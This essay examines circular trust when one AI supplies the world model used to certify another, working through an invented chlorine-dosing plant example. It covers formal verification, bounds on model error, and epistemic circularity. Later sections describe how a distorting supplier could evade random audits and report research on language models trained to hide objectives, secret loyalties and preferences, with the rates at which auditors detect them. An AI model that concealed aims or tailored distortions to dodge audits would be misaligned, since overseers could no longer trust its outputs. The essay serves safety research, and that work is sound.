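# Circular trust when one AI system supplies the model used to certify another

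## What does it mean for one AI to supply the model that certifies another?

Guaranteed-safe AI is a family of approaches in which researchers try to prove mathematically that an AI system will stay within stated limits. The proof is about a mathematical model of the system's surroundings, so it holds in the real world only as far as the model is accurate. Engineers can write this model themselves when the surroundings are simple and controlled, but probably not when the system deals with an economy, an ecosystem or a large number of people. One suggestion for those cases is to have another AI system build the model.

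People ask for a proof because they are unwilling to take a powerful AI on trust, but if another AI builds the model, they still have to trust that AI. A possible candidate for the job is Scientist AI, proposed by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, which would explain and predict without having goals of its own. Whether its lack of goals would remove the circularity depends on exactly what one AI supplies to the other and who relies on it.

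### A model, a specification and a verifier

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) named and defined the guaranteed safe AI family. A system belongs to the family if it comes with a quantitative guarantee that rests on three components. The world model describes mathematically how the world responds to the system's actions. The safety specification states precisely which outcomes are acceptable. The verifier is the procedure that proves, or at least bounds, how far the system meets the specification relative to the world model, and the checkable result it produces is the certificate. The guarantee can be a formal proof that the system never breaks the specification, or an upper bound on the probability that it does. Where neither is within reach, the definition also allows an estimate of such a bound that converges on the right value as computing power grows.

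In this invented example, an AI at a water-treatment plant decides every ten minutes how much chlorine to add to river water. (Dalrymple and colleagues list water supply among the infrastructure that guaranteed-safe methods might protect.) The AI's certificate covers 1,000 decisions, a little under a week. The specification requires that after every decision the chlorine in the water leaving the plant lies between a floor, below which microbes survive, and a ceiling, above which the water harms the people who drink it.

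Checking a rule such as "never add more than so many grams" would need no model of the world, since the rule concerns only the AI's outputs. But the chlorine level at the outlet depends on the dose and on the water's temperature, flow and load of organic matter, which uses up chlorine. To certify that level, the verifier needs a model that gives the probabilities of the water's next state from its present state and a dose. With that model, it might produce a certificate that the probability of the chlorine leaving the permitted band at any point in the 1,000 decisions is at most 0.1%.

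Engineers could write much of this model by hand. Hand-written models are already used to verify aircraft and self-driving-car controllers, and Dalrymple and colleagues think that writing a model by hand gives the best understanding of its assumptions. This approach suits the chemistry inside a tank but not the river, because what arrives at the intake depends on rain, the fertiliser that farmers spread upstream, a factory's discharges, and how all these people react to prices and rules. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that hand-written models can be accurate enough for AI systems that deal directly with human users, the economy or sensitive ecosystems, and conclude that a machine must learn or generate those models.

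People are the hardest part to model because, they remark, a readable and highly accurate model of human behaviour would itself amount to an artificial general intelligence. They suggest instead that the model list a set of things people might do and that the verifier check the specification against every one. This keeps the model readable but makes the guarantee harder to obtain. They also allow one certificate to mix strong and weak models, so the plant could combine hand-written tank chemistry with a machine-built model of the river. The AI that builds the river model is the supplier, and the dosing AI is the certified system.

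### Scientist AI as the supplier

Learning a model from data is risky because many machine-learning methods give confident but wrong answers in situations unlike their training data. In theory, the supplier can address this with a Bayesian method, keeping every theory of the river that fits the records and weighting each by its probability, rather than choosing one. Dalrymple and colleagues cite Bengio's 2024 work for a fuller account of this approach, and that citation links the two lines of research.

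*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) sets out the plan and calls it Scientist AI. The design has a world model, which generates causal theories to explain observations, and an inference machine, which answers questions by averaging over those theories. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) concentrates on the part that answers questions and calls it the Predictor. *The Case for Scientist AI*, a plain-language account from Bengio's nonprofit LawZero, gives an example in which the system receives the statement that it will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030 and returns a probability of 0.05.

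Before training, a step that LawZero calls contextualization sorts the raw material. Direct measurements, the outputs of executed code and proven results count as facts. Everything else is recorded only as a claim made by a particular source. If the plant's logbook has the entry "filter cleaned at 14:00", the dataset treats it as a fact that an operator wrote this, and the Predictor has to estimate how likely it is that someone cleaned the filter. Training then aims at the Bayesian posterior, meaning the probabilities that follow from a starting belief and a fixed body of data. It never favours a Predictor for the effects its answers would have in the world, and Bengio and colleagues base a formal safety argument on this property.

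The Predictor supplies both the answers and the estimates of harm that a guardrail uses to decide whether to release them. Before releasing an answer, the guardrail software gets two probabilities from the Predictor: that a specified harm will follow if the answer is released, and that the same harm will follow if it is not. Bengio and colleagues measure the gap between the two in log-odds, so that relative increases count. A rise in risk from 0.1% to 1% scores about 2.3 in natural logarithms, and so does a rise from 0.01% to 0.1%. If the gap exceeds a set threshold, the software returns "noprediction" instead of the answer. In LawZero's example, a user enters the statement that certain steps will yield at least five grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor puts the chance that this is true at 55% and the chance that releasing that figure will lead to harm at 30%, so the user gets no number.

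### The posterior and the real river

Bengio and colleagues distinguish three sets of probabilities. Q contains the Predictor's answers. P_n = P_0(· | D_n) is the posterior, meaning the starting belief P_0 after conditioning on n pieces of data D_n. P* describes how the world actually produces events. More computing power brings Q closer to P_n, but it doesn't bring P_n closer to P*. That requires more or better data, or a better starting belief.

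Suppose the supplier has two theories of the river. In the short theory, organic matter uses up chlorine at a rate that rises smoothly with temperature. The long theory adds that an algal bloom doubles the rate above 22 °C. The plant's records come from cool summers and contain no day above 22 °C, so both theories fit them equally well. Under the 2025 plan, a theory's starting weight halves with each extra bit of length. If the clause about the bloom adds three bits, the short theory starts with eight times the weight of the long one. The records don't change that ratio, so the posterior is 89% for the short theory and 11% for the long one. Even if the bloom is real, a Predictor with unlimited computing power and no mistakes in its inference still returns 11%, because the records contain no evidence of the bloom.

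The 11% is still useful because ordinary training, which looks for one model that fits, could easily have produced only the short theory. A verifier would find the danger if it checked the dosing AI against both theories, but not if it skipped every theory below 20%. Bengio and colleagues state their safety guarantee relative to P_n and acknowledge that their theorems do not settle whether a finite dataset holds enough information for the posterior to identify the relevant hazards.

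### From the records to a running plant

The plant's managers rely on different people and things at different stages. The work starts with sensor logs, laboratory tests, weather data and the logbook. At this stage the managers rely on the instruments, on whoever chose which records to include, and on the sorting of facts from claims. Bengio and colleagues require that nobody has curated the data adversarially. They give requirements for the sorting but no completed algorithm.

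The supplier then turns the records into a model. The managers now rely on the starting belief, the range of theories the supplier can express, and the amount of training. They also rely on a translation, because the Predictor works with statements in natural language, mathematics and code, while a verifier needs a formal object. No proof covers any of this work, because the proof starts from the finished model.

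People write the specification, but they can only use the variables in the model. If the river model has no variable for lead, the specification cannot set a limit on lead, even if the managers are worried about it. The supplier's choice of variables therefore limits what the specification can require.

The proof requires the least trust. Finding one may take an enormous search, but an untrusted AI can do it because checking a finished proof is far easier. Dalrymple and colleagues estimate that an adequate checker needs only a few hundred lines of human-written code. The managers rely on that code and on the verifier containing an accurate description of the dosing AI.

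Once the plant is running, they depend on sensors and pumps again, and on the installed software being the software the verifier examined. In *Safeguarded AI*, the May 2026 thesis of a research programme at the UK funding agency ARIA, Ammann stresses that someone who did not produce a proof needs good reason to believe it concerns the system in front of them. Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest a monitor that looks for signs that the model is inaccurate, with a trustworthy backup for when it finds them. A town needs water while engineers investigate, so the backup here might be a simple fixed dosing rule supervised by an operator.

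### What the supplier hands over

In the example so far, the supplier has delivered a complete world model. This is the most useful thing it could deliver, because the verifier can then explore doses and river conditions that nobody thought to ask about, and can certify all 1,000 decisions in advance. In the 2025 version of Scientist AI, the supplier would deliver a weighted collection of causal theories. *The Scientist AI*, an overview by Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026), describes a smaller goal for the nearer term. A generator proposes causal claims, a neutral estimator assesses them, and the exchange brings out "interpretable fragments of a world model" that were only implicit in the estimator. A full causal world model remains the eventual aim. A verifier could use the fragments only if someone had joined them and checked that nothing relevant was missing between them.

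Alternatively, the supplier might deliver probabilities of harm one at a time, on request. When the dosing AI proposes a dose, the Predictor estimates the probability that this dose pushes the chlorine out of its band, and the backup takes over if the probability is above some threshold. Bengio's group proposes this guardrail for AI agents in general, and it needs no formal verifier. However, it does not certify the week as a whole, because the plant would make at least 1,000 such queries, and a threshold that looks strict for one dose may allow too much total risk over the week.

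Such a set-up can still fall near the edge of the guaranteed-safe family, which includes estimates that converge as computing power increases. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI V1.2* (2024) added an objective for AI systems that estimate conditional probabilities with respect to a world model and, if the methods include adversarial training, accepted guarantees that hold only in the limit. Such a guarantee doesn't establish how far off the estimate is with the computing power that the plant actually has. Trust is most circular here because one AI provides both the model and the verdict, and there is no separate model to inspect.

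The supplier could also propose hypotheses and leave people to write the model. It might propose that algae double the river's demand for chlorine above 22 °C. Chemists would warm some river water, measure the demand, and add the clause to their own model if it held up. Bengio and colleagues describe a similar research cycle in the 2025 plan, in which the AI generates competing theories and suggests experiments to tell them apart, people carry out the experiments, and the results go back into the data. The chemists rely on the supplier much less because they can reject false hypotheses, but they cannot test a hypothesis that it never proposes. The model also grows only as fast as people can write and check it, which is the problem the AI supplier was meant to solve.

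### The state of the proposal

Nobody appears to have built the combination as of October 2026. Scientist AI is unfinished. Fornasiere and colleagues wrote in March 2026 that the work was under way and much remained to be done. The July paper by Bengio and colleagues covers only one component, the Predictor, and leaves the safety of larger systems around it out of scope. Bengio's papers also don't make supplying models to formal verifiers a main purpose. The three uses in the 2025 plan are to help human scientists, to serve as a guardrail for AI agents, and to assist research on building more capable AI safely. That plan does cite the guaranteed-safe work for the ideas that learning an explicit model can support safety guarantees and that a system can fall back on a simpler AI with guaranteed narrower bounds.

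ARIA's programme initially aimed to build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind a verified "gatekeeper". By May 2026, Ammann judged timely international agreement on this less likely, and the programme had shifted £18 million from training machine-learning systems to tools for formal modelling and proof. In her thesis, teams of people and AI agents write world models together. She also observes that as proofs become easier to produce, trust concentrates in the specifications and the assumptions around them, which people must then audit.

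Some of the methods needed for a trial already exist. Bengio and colleagues report in the 2025 plan that neural networks can already sample causal models from an approximate posterior, though only for specialised subjects and for theories short enough for a fairly small network to output. One river and one treatment plant might fit within those limits, but an economy would not.

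## What does the certificate prove, and where does the trust go?

Suppose a trial at the water-treatment plant went ahead. The managers wanted the probability of the chlorine leaving its permitted band during the 1,000 decisions to be at most 0.1%, and the verifier proved a bound of 0.01%. The proof guarantees that bound only if the river and the tanks behave as the world model describes, and it cannot show whether they do.

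*Probing the Improbable* (2008), which examines an assessment of the dangers of particle-physics experiments, argues that a scientific risk assessment likewise gives the probability of a hazard only on the condition that its main argument is correct. This matters most when the estimated probability is very small. If there is a 1% chance that the river model leaves out something important, and a 5% chance of a breach in that case, the omission alone contributes 0.05%, five times the figure the verifier proved. The same omission would hardly change an estimate of 20%.

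### What a proof checker can take over

A formal proof is a sequence of lines, each of which must follow from earlier lines by one of a fixed set of rules. The checker tests every line and, if it is correct, rejects any proof with an invalid step, so the proof can come from an untrusted AI. Under the de Bruijn criterion, named after the mathematician Nicolaas de Bruijn, a small program that people can inspect should be able to check any formal proof.

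*A Trustworthy Proof Checker* (2002) describes such a program for proof-carrying code, in which a program comes with a proof of its own safety. Users had to trust fewer than 2,700 lines, including the logic and the definition of safety as well as the checker. A short definition of safety is plausible there because a program runs on a processor that engineers designed and documented, whereas a definition of safe dosing has to account for the river.

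The model of the river enters the proof as a set of premises. Suppose the model has organic matter using up 0.5 milligrams of chlorine per litre when the true figure is 1.0. The verifier can derive a valid proof from the wrong number, and the checker will accept it, because it only checks that each line follows the rules. The checker can therefore catch a dishonest prover, but not errors or deception in the model. Inconsistent premises are a further problem. *The kernel and the De Bruijn criterion*, a course text, points out that inconsistent axioms prove too much, however good the software is. If the supplier's assumptions contradict one another, a valid proof exists for any bound on the risk, including zero.

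People can catch some of these faults by reading the proof. *The de Bruijn criterion vs the LCF architecture* (Paulson, 2022) argues that proofs should be legible, partly because a legible proof can expose an incorrect definition when its steps depart from the expected reasoning. A chemist who saw that the plant's proof never mentions temperature would ask why. This safeguard weakens if an enormous machine search produces a proof millions of lines long.

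### The trusted base

The trusted base is everything that must be correct for the certificate to mean what it says. If the managers want to apply the certificate to the real plant, it contains:

- the logic and the checker, along with the hardware and compiler behind them (a compiler can plant a flaw that appears in nobody's source code, as Ken Thompson showed in 1984);
- the safety specification;
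- the formal description of the dosing AI, which has to match the installed software;
- the world model, including the range of conditions it covers;
- any figure for the model's error that the managers use to turn the proved bound into a real one;
- the sensors and pumps through which the dosing AI deals with the water.

The list does not include the procedure that found the proof or the dosing AI's training and motives. Dalrymple and colleagues stress that the approach does not depend on how engineers produced the certified system, and that the guarantee holds even if nobody can interpret how the system works. The main attraction of a certificate is that the managers no longer need to judge the dosing AI's character, only the model and the other items on the list.

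How far the managers have to trust the supplier depends on how thoroughly people can check the model. Dalrymple and colleagues rank ways of obtaining a world model by how much safety each would give if it worked. Near the bottom is a trained black-box simulator, which the managers can run but not read. Above it are machine-learned causal models that people test by checking whether they give enough credence to specific human-written models, then models that experts have fully audited, then models formally proved to be sound abstractions of physical law. The top option uses no world model and requires the specification to hold in every possible world. That removes the supplier from the trusted base, but it would not work at the plant because no dose of chlorine is right in every possible world.

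Dalrymple and colleagues answer the objection that the world may be too complex to model by arguing that every strategy for making AI safe rests on beliefs about the world, and that a world model makes those beliefs explicit. This is a good reason to have a model but a weaker reason to accept one from an AI, because an explicit assumption only helps people who can find and judge it.

### Adding the model's error to the proved bound

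The managers can still say something about the real river if they know how wrong the model might be. Let e be the most that the model's probability for any event in the ten minutes after a decision can differ from the true probability, whatever the state of the water and the dose.

Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, show how such errors build up over time. They track the overlap between the model's probabilities and the real ones, which they calculate by taking the smaller of the two for each possible state and adding these up. Identical distributions have an overlap of 1. The model and the river start from the same state, and each step keeps at least a fraction 1 − e of the overlap that was there before, so after n steps at least (1 − e)ⁿ remains. (Lobel and Parr measure the error of a step as a sum of absolute differences, which is twice e.)

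To apply this to a breach at any point in the week, add a marker to the state that switches on when the chlorine leaves its band and never switches off. There was a breach during the week if the marker is on at the end. Inside the model, this has a probability of at most b, the proved bound. In the real plant the probability can exceed that by no more than the part of the distributions that fails to overlap:

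real probability of a breach ≤ b + 1 − (1 − e)ⁿ ≤ b + n·e

For the plant, b is 0.0001 and n is 1,000. Suppose that e is 0.000001, so the model is never wrong by more than one in a million about any single decision. The real bound is then 0.0001 + 1,000 × 0.000001 = 0.0011, or 0.11%. This exceeds the managers' target of 0.1%, even though the verifier's own bound was ten times lower than the target. The model's error accounts for ten-elevenths of the total. Halving that error would lower the bound to 0.06%, while a perfect proof with b = 0 would lower it only to 0.1%. Over a year of 52,560 decisions, the model's error would add about 5 percentage points to the verifier's bound.

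The simple sum overstates the risk when errors are large. With an e of 0.001, n·e comes to 100%, while the exact expression gives 63%. Lobel and Parr trace this to the older analysis, which in effect lets the model keep misplacing probability at each step after it has misplaced all there is. Their own bound cannot be improved without more information about the errors. Suppose water inside the band always stays there in the model, but the real river pushes it out with probability e at each step. Then b is zero and the real risk is exactly 1 − (1 − e)ⁿ. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) concludes from their result that improvements must come from how people train the model, not from sharper analysis of the gap.

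A footnote by Dalrymple and colleagues covers the case where b is zero. If there is reason to believe that the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each of n steps, and a proof shows that the system meets its specification in the model, then people should believe that it will do so in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For the plant this gives 99.90%, and adding the verifier's 0.0001 to the remaining 0.0010 gives 0.0011 again. The product is valid only if ε also holds at each step given that nothing has gone wrong so far. If ε holds only for each step separately, n·ε is the safe bound on the probability that the model is wrong at some step, though the difference here is less than one in a million.

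The harder requirement is that e has to cover every condition the plant meets. Suppose the model has no clause for algal blooms above 22 °C. On a hot afternoon it might assign a probability of 0.1% to a low reading that actually occurs 30% of the time. The error is about 0.3 per decision, so four such decisions push n·e above 1 and make the bound useless. In a cool week the same flaw would have no effect, because only errors along the path the plant actually takes count. But the managers don't know that path in advance, and the dosing AI's own choices help determine it.

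One way to avoid adding a margin for the model's error is to have the model allow for more than the river can do. Dalrymple and colleagues ask for this kind of conservative over-approximation where it is feasible. If the model permits any chlorine demand between 0.3 and 3 milligrams per litre and the real demand always stays in that range, a bound that holds for every permitted value also holds for the river. The proof is harder, as with the lists of possible human behaviour, and someone still has to be right about the range.

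### Where the error figure comes from

The managers could try to establish e by watching the river. Even if every error were visible as an event the model had ruled out, a standard statistical rule implies that they would need about three million decisions without an error to show, with 95% confidence, that the error rate is at most one in a million. At one decision every ten minutes, that would take 57 years, and farms, factories and the climate would all change in that time.

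The supplier could estimate its model's error in a few seconds, but then both terms of the sum would depend on the supplier. The verifier calculated b inside the supplier's model, and e would be the supplier's own estimate of how wrong that model is. A supplier that had overlooked the bloom would report a small error for hot days as well as cool ones, and the real bound would look acceptable.

### A longer chain, an endless chain and a circle

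Relying on a supplier is not circular in itself. The safety of the dosing AI depends on the river model, and the model's accuracy depends on the supplier. If chemists judge the supplier by comparing its forecasts with river water samples, the dependency moves back one step, to people and instruments independent of the supplier. This is an improvement if the forecasts are easier to check than the dosing AI.

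The managers might instead demand a certificate for the supplier. That certificate would need its own world model, describing how the supplier turns records into theories and how those theories compare with real rivers. If a second AI wrote this model, that AI would need a certificate too, and so on. Every certificate holds only if its world model is accurate, so adding certificates never removes the condition. The regress stops only when someone accepts a link on other grounds, such as a measurement or an expert's judgement.

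The arrangement becomes circular when the evidence for trusting the supplier comes from the supplier. In the plainest case, the managers judge the supplier with its own model. They simulate 10,000 weeks in the river model, compare the supplier's forecasts with the simulated outcomes, and find an excellent match. The evidence can also come from a related system, such as another AI that the same company trained on the same records from cool summers. Its agreement with the supplier shows little about hot weather. Or the evidence can come from the certified system, if the dosing AI analyses the plant's data and reports that the river model has been accurate. The managers would then be trusting the model because of a report from the AI they used it to certify.

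The safety argument for Scientist AI itself contains a subtler case. Bengio and colleagues judge how dangerous a Predictor is by the harm its use would cause according to the posterior, which is also the Predictor's training target. They present this as an advantage because it turns the question of whether training carries over to deployment into one of how well training optimises its objective. The argument isn't fully circular, because the starting belief and the data fix the posterior regardless of the Predictor's output. However, the posterior gives the bloom a probability of only 11%, so the theorem meant to reassure the managers about their supplier heavily discounts harm from the bloom.

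### Can circular support be worth anything?

Philosophers have long studied this kind of circle, mostly in human faculties. Alston (1986), in *Epistemic Circularity*, considers how someone might show that sense perception is reliable. The obvious method is to check its track record by collecting many perceptual beliefs and counting how many were true. But to find out whether there really was a goldfinch outside the window, someone has to look. A camera doesn't help, because someone has to look at the photograph, or at the instrument that reads it. Alston calls the argument epistemically circular, because anyone who uses it already relies in practice on perception being reliable. It isn't logically circular, because that conclusion isn't among its premises.

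Jonathan Vogel's example from 2000, retold in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity*, shows how little evidence such a record can provide. Roxanne believes whatever her car's fuel gauge indicates, though she has never checked it. Each time it reads "full," she concludes that the tank is full and counts this as a success. After a perfect record of successes, she concludes that the gauge is reliable. It is, but her procedure, which Vogel calls bootstrapping, doesn't seem able to show that. Titelbaum, in *Tell Me You Love Me*, identifies the problem as a no-lose investigation, one that could support its conclusion but never undermine it. The plant could make the same mistake without noticing. If a sensor fails and the software fills the gap in the records with the model's estimates, anyone who later scores the model against those records will, like Roxanne, be checking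 it against its own output.

Alston nevertheless defends circular support up to a point. On many theories of knowledge, a belief formed normally through the senses is justified unless there is reason to doubt it, even if nobody has first proved that the senses are reliable. The premises of the track-record argument can then be justified, and so can its conclusion. He concedes that the argument cannot rationally persuade anyone who doubts the conclusion, since they will also doubt the premises. In later work, which the encyclopedia quotes, he adds that the same defence would work for a crystal ball, because if the ball is reliable, its record will show that it is.

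*Is Epistemic Circularity Bad?* replies with a distinction that suits the plant better. It is foolish to use a crystal ball to confirm itself, and dogmatic to believe a witness merely because he says he is reliable, but a critical listener can use a witness's rich body of testimony to judge him. *What's the matter with epistemic circularity?* (2014) defends, with qualifications, the related view that consulting a doubtful source about its own reliability is no worse than consulting it about anything else. Bondy, by contrast, argues that the main defences of circular arguments face important difficulties.

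In the benign version at the plant, the supplier forecasts rainfall, flow, turbidity and chlorine demand, and the managers check whether the forecasts are consistent with each other. If the model predicts heavy rain upstream and a falling river, the managers can tell that something is wrong with it without taking a measurement. Because the model can fail this check, passing is some evidence in its favor. How much evidence depends on the kind of error. The encyclopedia uses the example of eyesight. People with randomly unreliable eyesight would form many inconsistent beliefs and could notice the problem, whereas people with systematically unreliable eyesight would go on believing it reliable. Similarly, a model that leaves out the bloom is consistent, so it would pass the managers' check.

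Even this limited support is lost once there is a specific reason for doubt. The philosopher Michael Bergmann, whose argument the encyclopedia summarises, points out that someone with reason to think a source unreliable cannot restore confidence in it by using beliefs from that source. If the outlet sensor shows two low readings to which the model assigned almost no probability, further forecasts from the supplier cannot settle whether the model or the sensor is at fault, so the managers need a second sensor or a laboratory test.

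Alston's defence applies to what he calls basic sources, where any otherwise convincing argument for a source's reliability must rely on the source itself. The senses are plausibly basic for human beings, so people have to accept some circularity in trusting them. An AI that models a river is not basic, because chemists can sample the water, so the managers don't need Alston's defence. A supplier that models a national economy over ten years would be much closer to basic. People could check some of its forecasts as the years passed, but for the rest they might have little to rely on except other AI systems and the supplier itself.

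## How does an honest error in the model differ from a deliberate distortion?

When the plant's chemists sample the river on a hot afternoon, they might find that it uses up twice as much chlorine as the supplier's model predicts. Perhaps the supplier had no records of hot days. Or perhaps the supplier, or someone who helped build it, stood to gain from a model that makes the plant look safe. The certificate is wrong by the same amount either way, but the explanation affects what the managers should expect of the untested entries.

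An honest error comes from limited data, computation or assumptions and serves no aim. A deliberate distortion serves an aim, either the supplier's own or that of someone who shaped the supplier. The supplier need not be conscious for a distortion to be deliberate. In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (September 2026), Bengio explains that he uses "seeking" as shorthand for a mechanism when he writes about AI systems. A system that learns by trial and error behaves as if it were pursuing whatever its training rewarded, whether or not it has any experiences.

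In principle, one way to tell a deliberate distortion from an honest error is that the distortion would have been different if the supplier's training, or the person shaping it, had favoured a different outcome. A gap in the records of hot days, for example, would be the same no matter who benefited from it.

### Borderline cases

Some errors come from the text the supplier learned from. If a factory's consultants regularly understate its discharges, a language model that learns to imitate their reports will understate them too. Bengio notes that the people who wrote the text these models imitate were pursuing goals, and that its patterns reflect those goals. The supplier has no aim of its own here, but its errors all favour the factory and occur where the factory has something to hide. An auditor should treat them as distortions, even though the consultants meant to mislead a regulator and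 had never heard of the supplier. Other biases in text have no aim behind them. If hydrologists write mostly about large rivers, the supplier's model of a small one will be poor, and that is an honest error. Scientist AI separates facts from claims to handle cases like the factory's, recording only that the consultants reported a figure. This helps less if nobody else ever measured the discharge.

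A supplier might also produce the answers its users want. Developers train many language models on the approval of human raters, and Bengio points out that flattering text often scores better than true text. The managers want a low risk figure. If their ratings helped to train the supplier, it could drift towards models of the river that lead to certificates showing low risk, without anyone planning it. These errors would be distortions, because they would exist due to their effect on the managers. They would also be unlikely to draw complaints, since the people best placed to object would be pleased with the result. The Scientist AI design excludes this kind of training.

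Finally, someone could manipulate the data or the starting belief of a neutral supplier. Bengio and colleagues call a Predictor honest if its starting belief, range of models and data determine its answers, regardless of what those answers would bring about. Such a Predictor can still deliver a distorted model. In the earlier example, the clause about algal blooms added three bits to a theory, and the bloom had a probability of 11%. But the length of a clause depends on the language in which the theories are written. If someone designed that language so that the clause took ten bits, the probability would fall to about 0.1%, and an honest supplier would report that figure.

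Bengio and colleagues exclude engineered data and starting beliefs from their safety argument. They think that selecting data to make the posterior cause a particular effect would be difficult, and that this is very unlikely to happen by accident. Their claim is more plausible for a dataset covering much of recorded knowledge than for the records of one river, where deleting a few hot days might be enough. They also exclude harm from honest, uncoordinated mistakes. Their theorem therefore concerns only aims that arise inside the Predictor.

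### What a random check can find

Say that the river model has 1,000 entries, each a number or rule that a chemist can test, and that the managers can afford 50 tests. They choose the entries at random. If 20 entries are wrong, the probability that the tests miss all of them is

(950/1000) × (949/999) × … × (931/981) ≈ 0.35

so they catch at least one with a probability of about 65%. The tests also tell the managers something about the untested entries. One error among 50 suggests about 20 in the whole model, and the managers can widen their safety margin or send the model back.

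Suppose someone wanted the plant to pass and changed only the two entries that matter most on hot days. The probability that 50 random tests of the 1,000 entries would catch at least one of them is 1 − (950/1000) × (949/999), or about 10%. For a 95% chance of catching at least one error, the managers would need 138 tests if there were 20 errors and 777 if there were two. The two errors could still do more damage than the 20, because someone chose them for their effect.

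If the person also knows which entries the chemists will test, the probability of catching the errors is zero. The person can learn this from the chemists' routine, without a leaked list. If they always take their samples on weekday mornings, they won't catch errors about hot afternoons. Choosing the tests at random, after the supplier has handed over a final model, removes this advantage but still leaves the managers with only a 10% chance of catching the errors. That figure holds only if a test always exposes a wrong entry. If the two errors are small enough to be mistaken for measurement noise half the time, the chance falls to about 5%.

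Honest errors aren't always scattered, though. The missing clause about blooms is a single error confined to hot days, and testing 50 of the 1,000 entries at random would find it only 5% of the time. An optimiser that searches for easy ways to satisfy the certificate may also pick out the honest errors that do the most harm. The more dependable difference is that honest errors don't change in response to the audit. The managers can look for places where the records are thin, announce that they will test hot days, and find the missing clause. A distorter who hears the announcement and can still edit the model will move the error somewhere else.

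### Does an aim leave a statistical signature?

Bengio and colleagues concede that it is hard to be sure of intention, but argue that it can be recognised statistically because it reliably produces outcomes that unaimed behaviour would almost never reach. They compare such an outcome to a needle in a haystack, which nobody finds reliably without some signal that they are getting closer. The harms they have in mind would require a Predictor to understate danger either by a very large amount or in many answers that fit together. They use this idea to argue that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous Predictor. A regulator or a town council might hope to use it instead to catch a supplier that distorts its model.

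In a favourable case, the chemists remeasure ten entries and find that all ten are wrong in the direction that makes the plant look safe. If honest errors were independent and equally likely to go either way, the chance of this would be 1 in 1,024. But if all ten entries came from the same records of cool summers, one gap in those records could have pushed them all the same way, and the chance would be closer to one in two. The council can recognise the pattern as a sign of deliberate distortion only if it knows how an honest supplier would have erred.

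Bengio and colleagues define that standard as the posterior, which generally takes too much computation to calculate exactly. The chemists can measure the gap between the model and the river, but not how much of it lies between the Predictor and the posterior and how much between the posterior and the river. If someone has manipulated the data, the Predictor may match its posterior perfectly, and the only evidence of intent is in the records.

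The council also has to say in advance which outcome it suspects the supplier of favouring. After seeing the errors, it could ask whether they favour the factory, the chlorine vendor, the town's budget or hundreds of other interests. If it tested 1,000 unrelated patterns, each with a one in 1,024 chance of appearing by accident, it should expect about one to match even if the supplier were honest.

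"Reliably" also implies repeated trials. The theorem by Bengio and colleagues gives a probability over possible training runs, while the council has a single trained supplier. The council could still ask that supplier many questions, and the Predictor keeps no memory between queries that would help it follow a plan across them. If the supplier modelled 200 rivers that chemists already understood well, the results would reveal a general tendency to understate danger, but not a distortion confined to the town's own river.

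Deliberate distortion is hardest to tell from honest error when the distorter needs to change very little. Two honest errors, each equally likely to go either way, will both make the plant look safe a quarter of the time. If the Predictor acted as a guardrail for the plant and judged each dose separately, it would have to understate the danger repeatedly. But a complete world model serves all 1,000 decisions, so one false entry about hot days has the effect of many false answers. If the auditors thought to ask related questions, such as ones about warm lakes and reservoirs, the supplier might have to distort those answers too, or they would contradict the false entry.

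### Searching for hidden aims in language models

An auditor could look for a hidden aim in the supplier instead of looking for patterns in the river model. Researchers practise this with auditing games, in which one team trains a language model to have a hidden aim and another team tries to find it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to exploit flaws in how its training scored it, and to conceal this. Three of the four auditing teams found the aim.

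Human teams can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, published in July 2025, replaced them with AI agents. A single agent found the hidden aim 13% of the time under realistic conditions, often because it fixed on an early guess. Combining the findings of many agents run in parallel raised the rate to 42%. The most important tools read the model's internal workings and searched its training data, and an outside auditor could use them only if the developer allowed it. The researchers developed and tested the agents on the same game, so the figures may overstate the agents' ability.

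*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) extended the test to 56 versions of one language model. Each had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery, inventing citations or a subtle preference for one country's interests, and had been trained not to confess it. An AI investigator questioned each version and then submitted ten guesses. When the investigator could only chat with the model, at least one guess was right in 35.5% of runs. This rose to 58.0% with the best additional tool, which had a second AI write varied passages for the suspect model to continue.

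The results depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the suspect model. Averaged over the tools, the success rate was 51.3% for the easiest group, which had learned its behaviours from documents describing them. It was 22.2% for the hardest group, which had learned from example conversations and had been trained more strongly not to confess. Behaviours that appear in ordinary conversation, such as flattery, were easy to find. One version expressed scepticism about AI regulation only when someone raised specific legislation. The investigator identified this in 1 of 16 runs by chatting, and in 15 of 16 with either of the two tools that worked best on it.

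These rates limit how much a clean audit can reassure the managers. If they think there is a 10% chance that their supplier has a hidden aim, a clean audit should lower their estimate to about 4.5%, assuming the audit would find such an aim 58% of the time and never raise a false alarm. If it would find one only 22% of the time, their estimate should fall only to about 8%.

Auditors do worse still when the aim is narrow. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained models to favour one politician secretly, and only in particular circumstances. Standard questioning never exposed the loyalty unless the auditors already knew whom it favoured, and even then the best technique worked in only 17% of attempts. Checking the training data worked better. An AI reviewer picked out planted examples even when they made up only about 3% of the data, though it was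 less precise than when there were more. Such a check would help against someone who adds false records to a neutral supplier's data, but not against someone who deletes the hot days, because there would be no suspicious record to read.

*Distill to Detect* (Talaei, Chinta and colleagues, 2026) explains that an auditor has to search for a hidden preference without knowing its topic, while whoever hid it knows the topic and can confirm that the model looks normal on everything else. The paper's two test models secretly preferred owls among animals and Fanta among drinks, and an automated auditor identified these preferences in 37% and 33% of sessions. The researchers then trained a small add-on to the original model from which each test model derived, to reproduce the difference between the two. The add-on had about 4 million adjustable values, compared with 3 billion in the model, so it could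 not copy every difference. It kept the preference, which was consistent, and lost the scattered changes that had masked it. When the auditor questioned the original model with the add-on attached, it identified the preferences in 70% and 100% of sessions.

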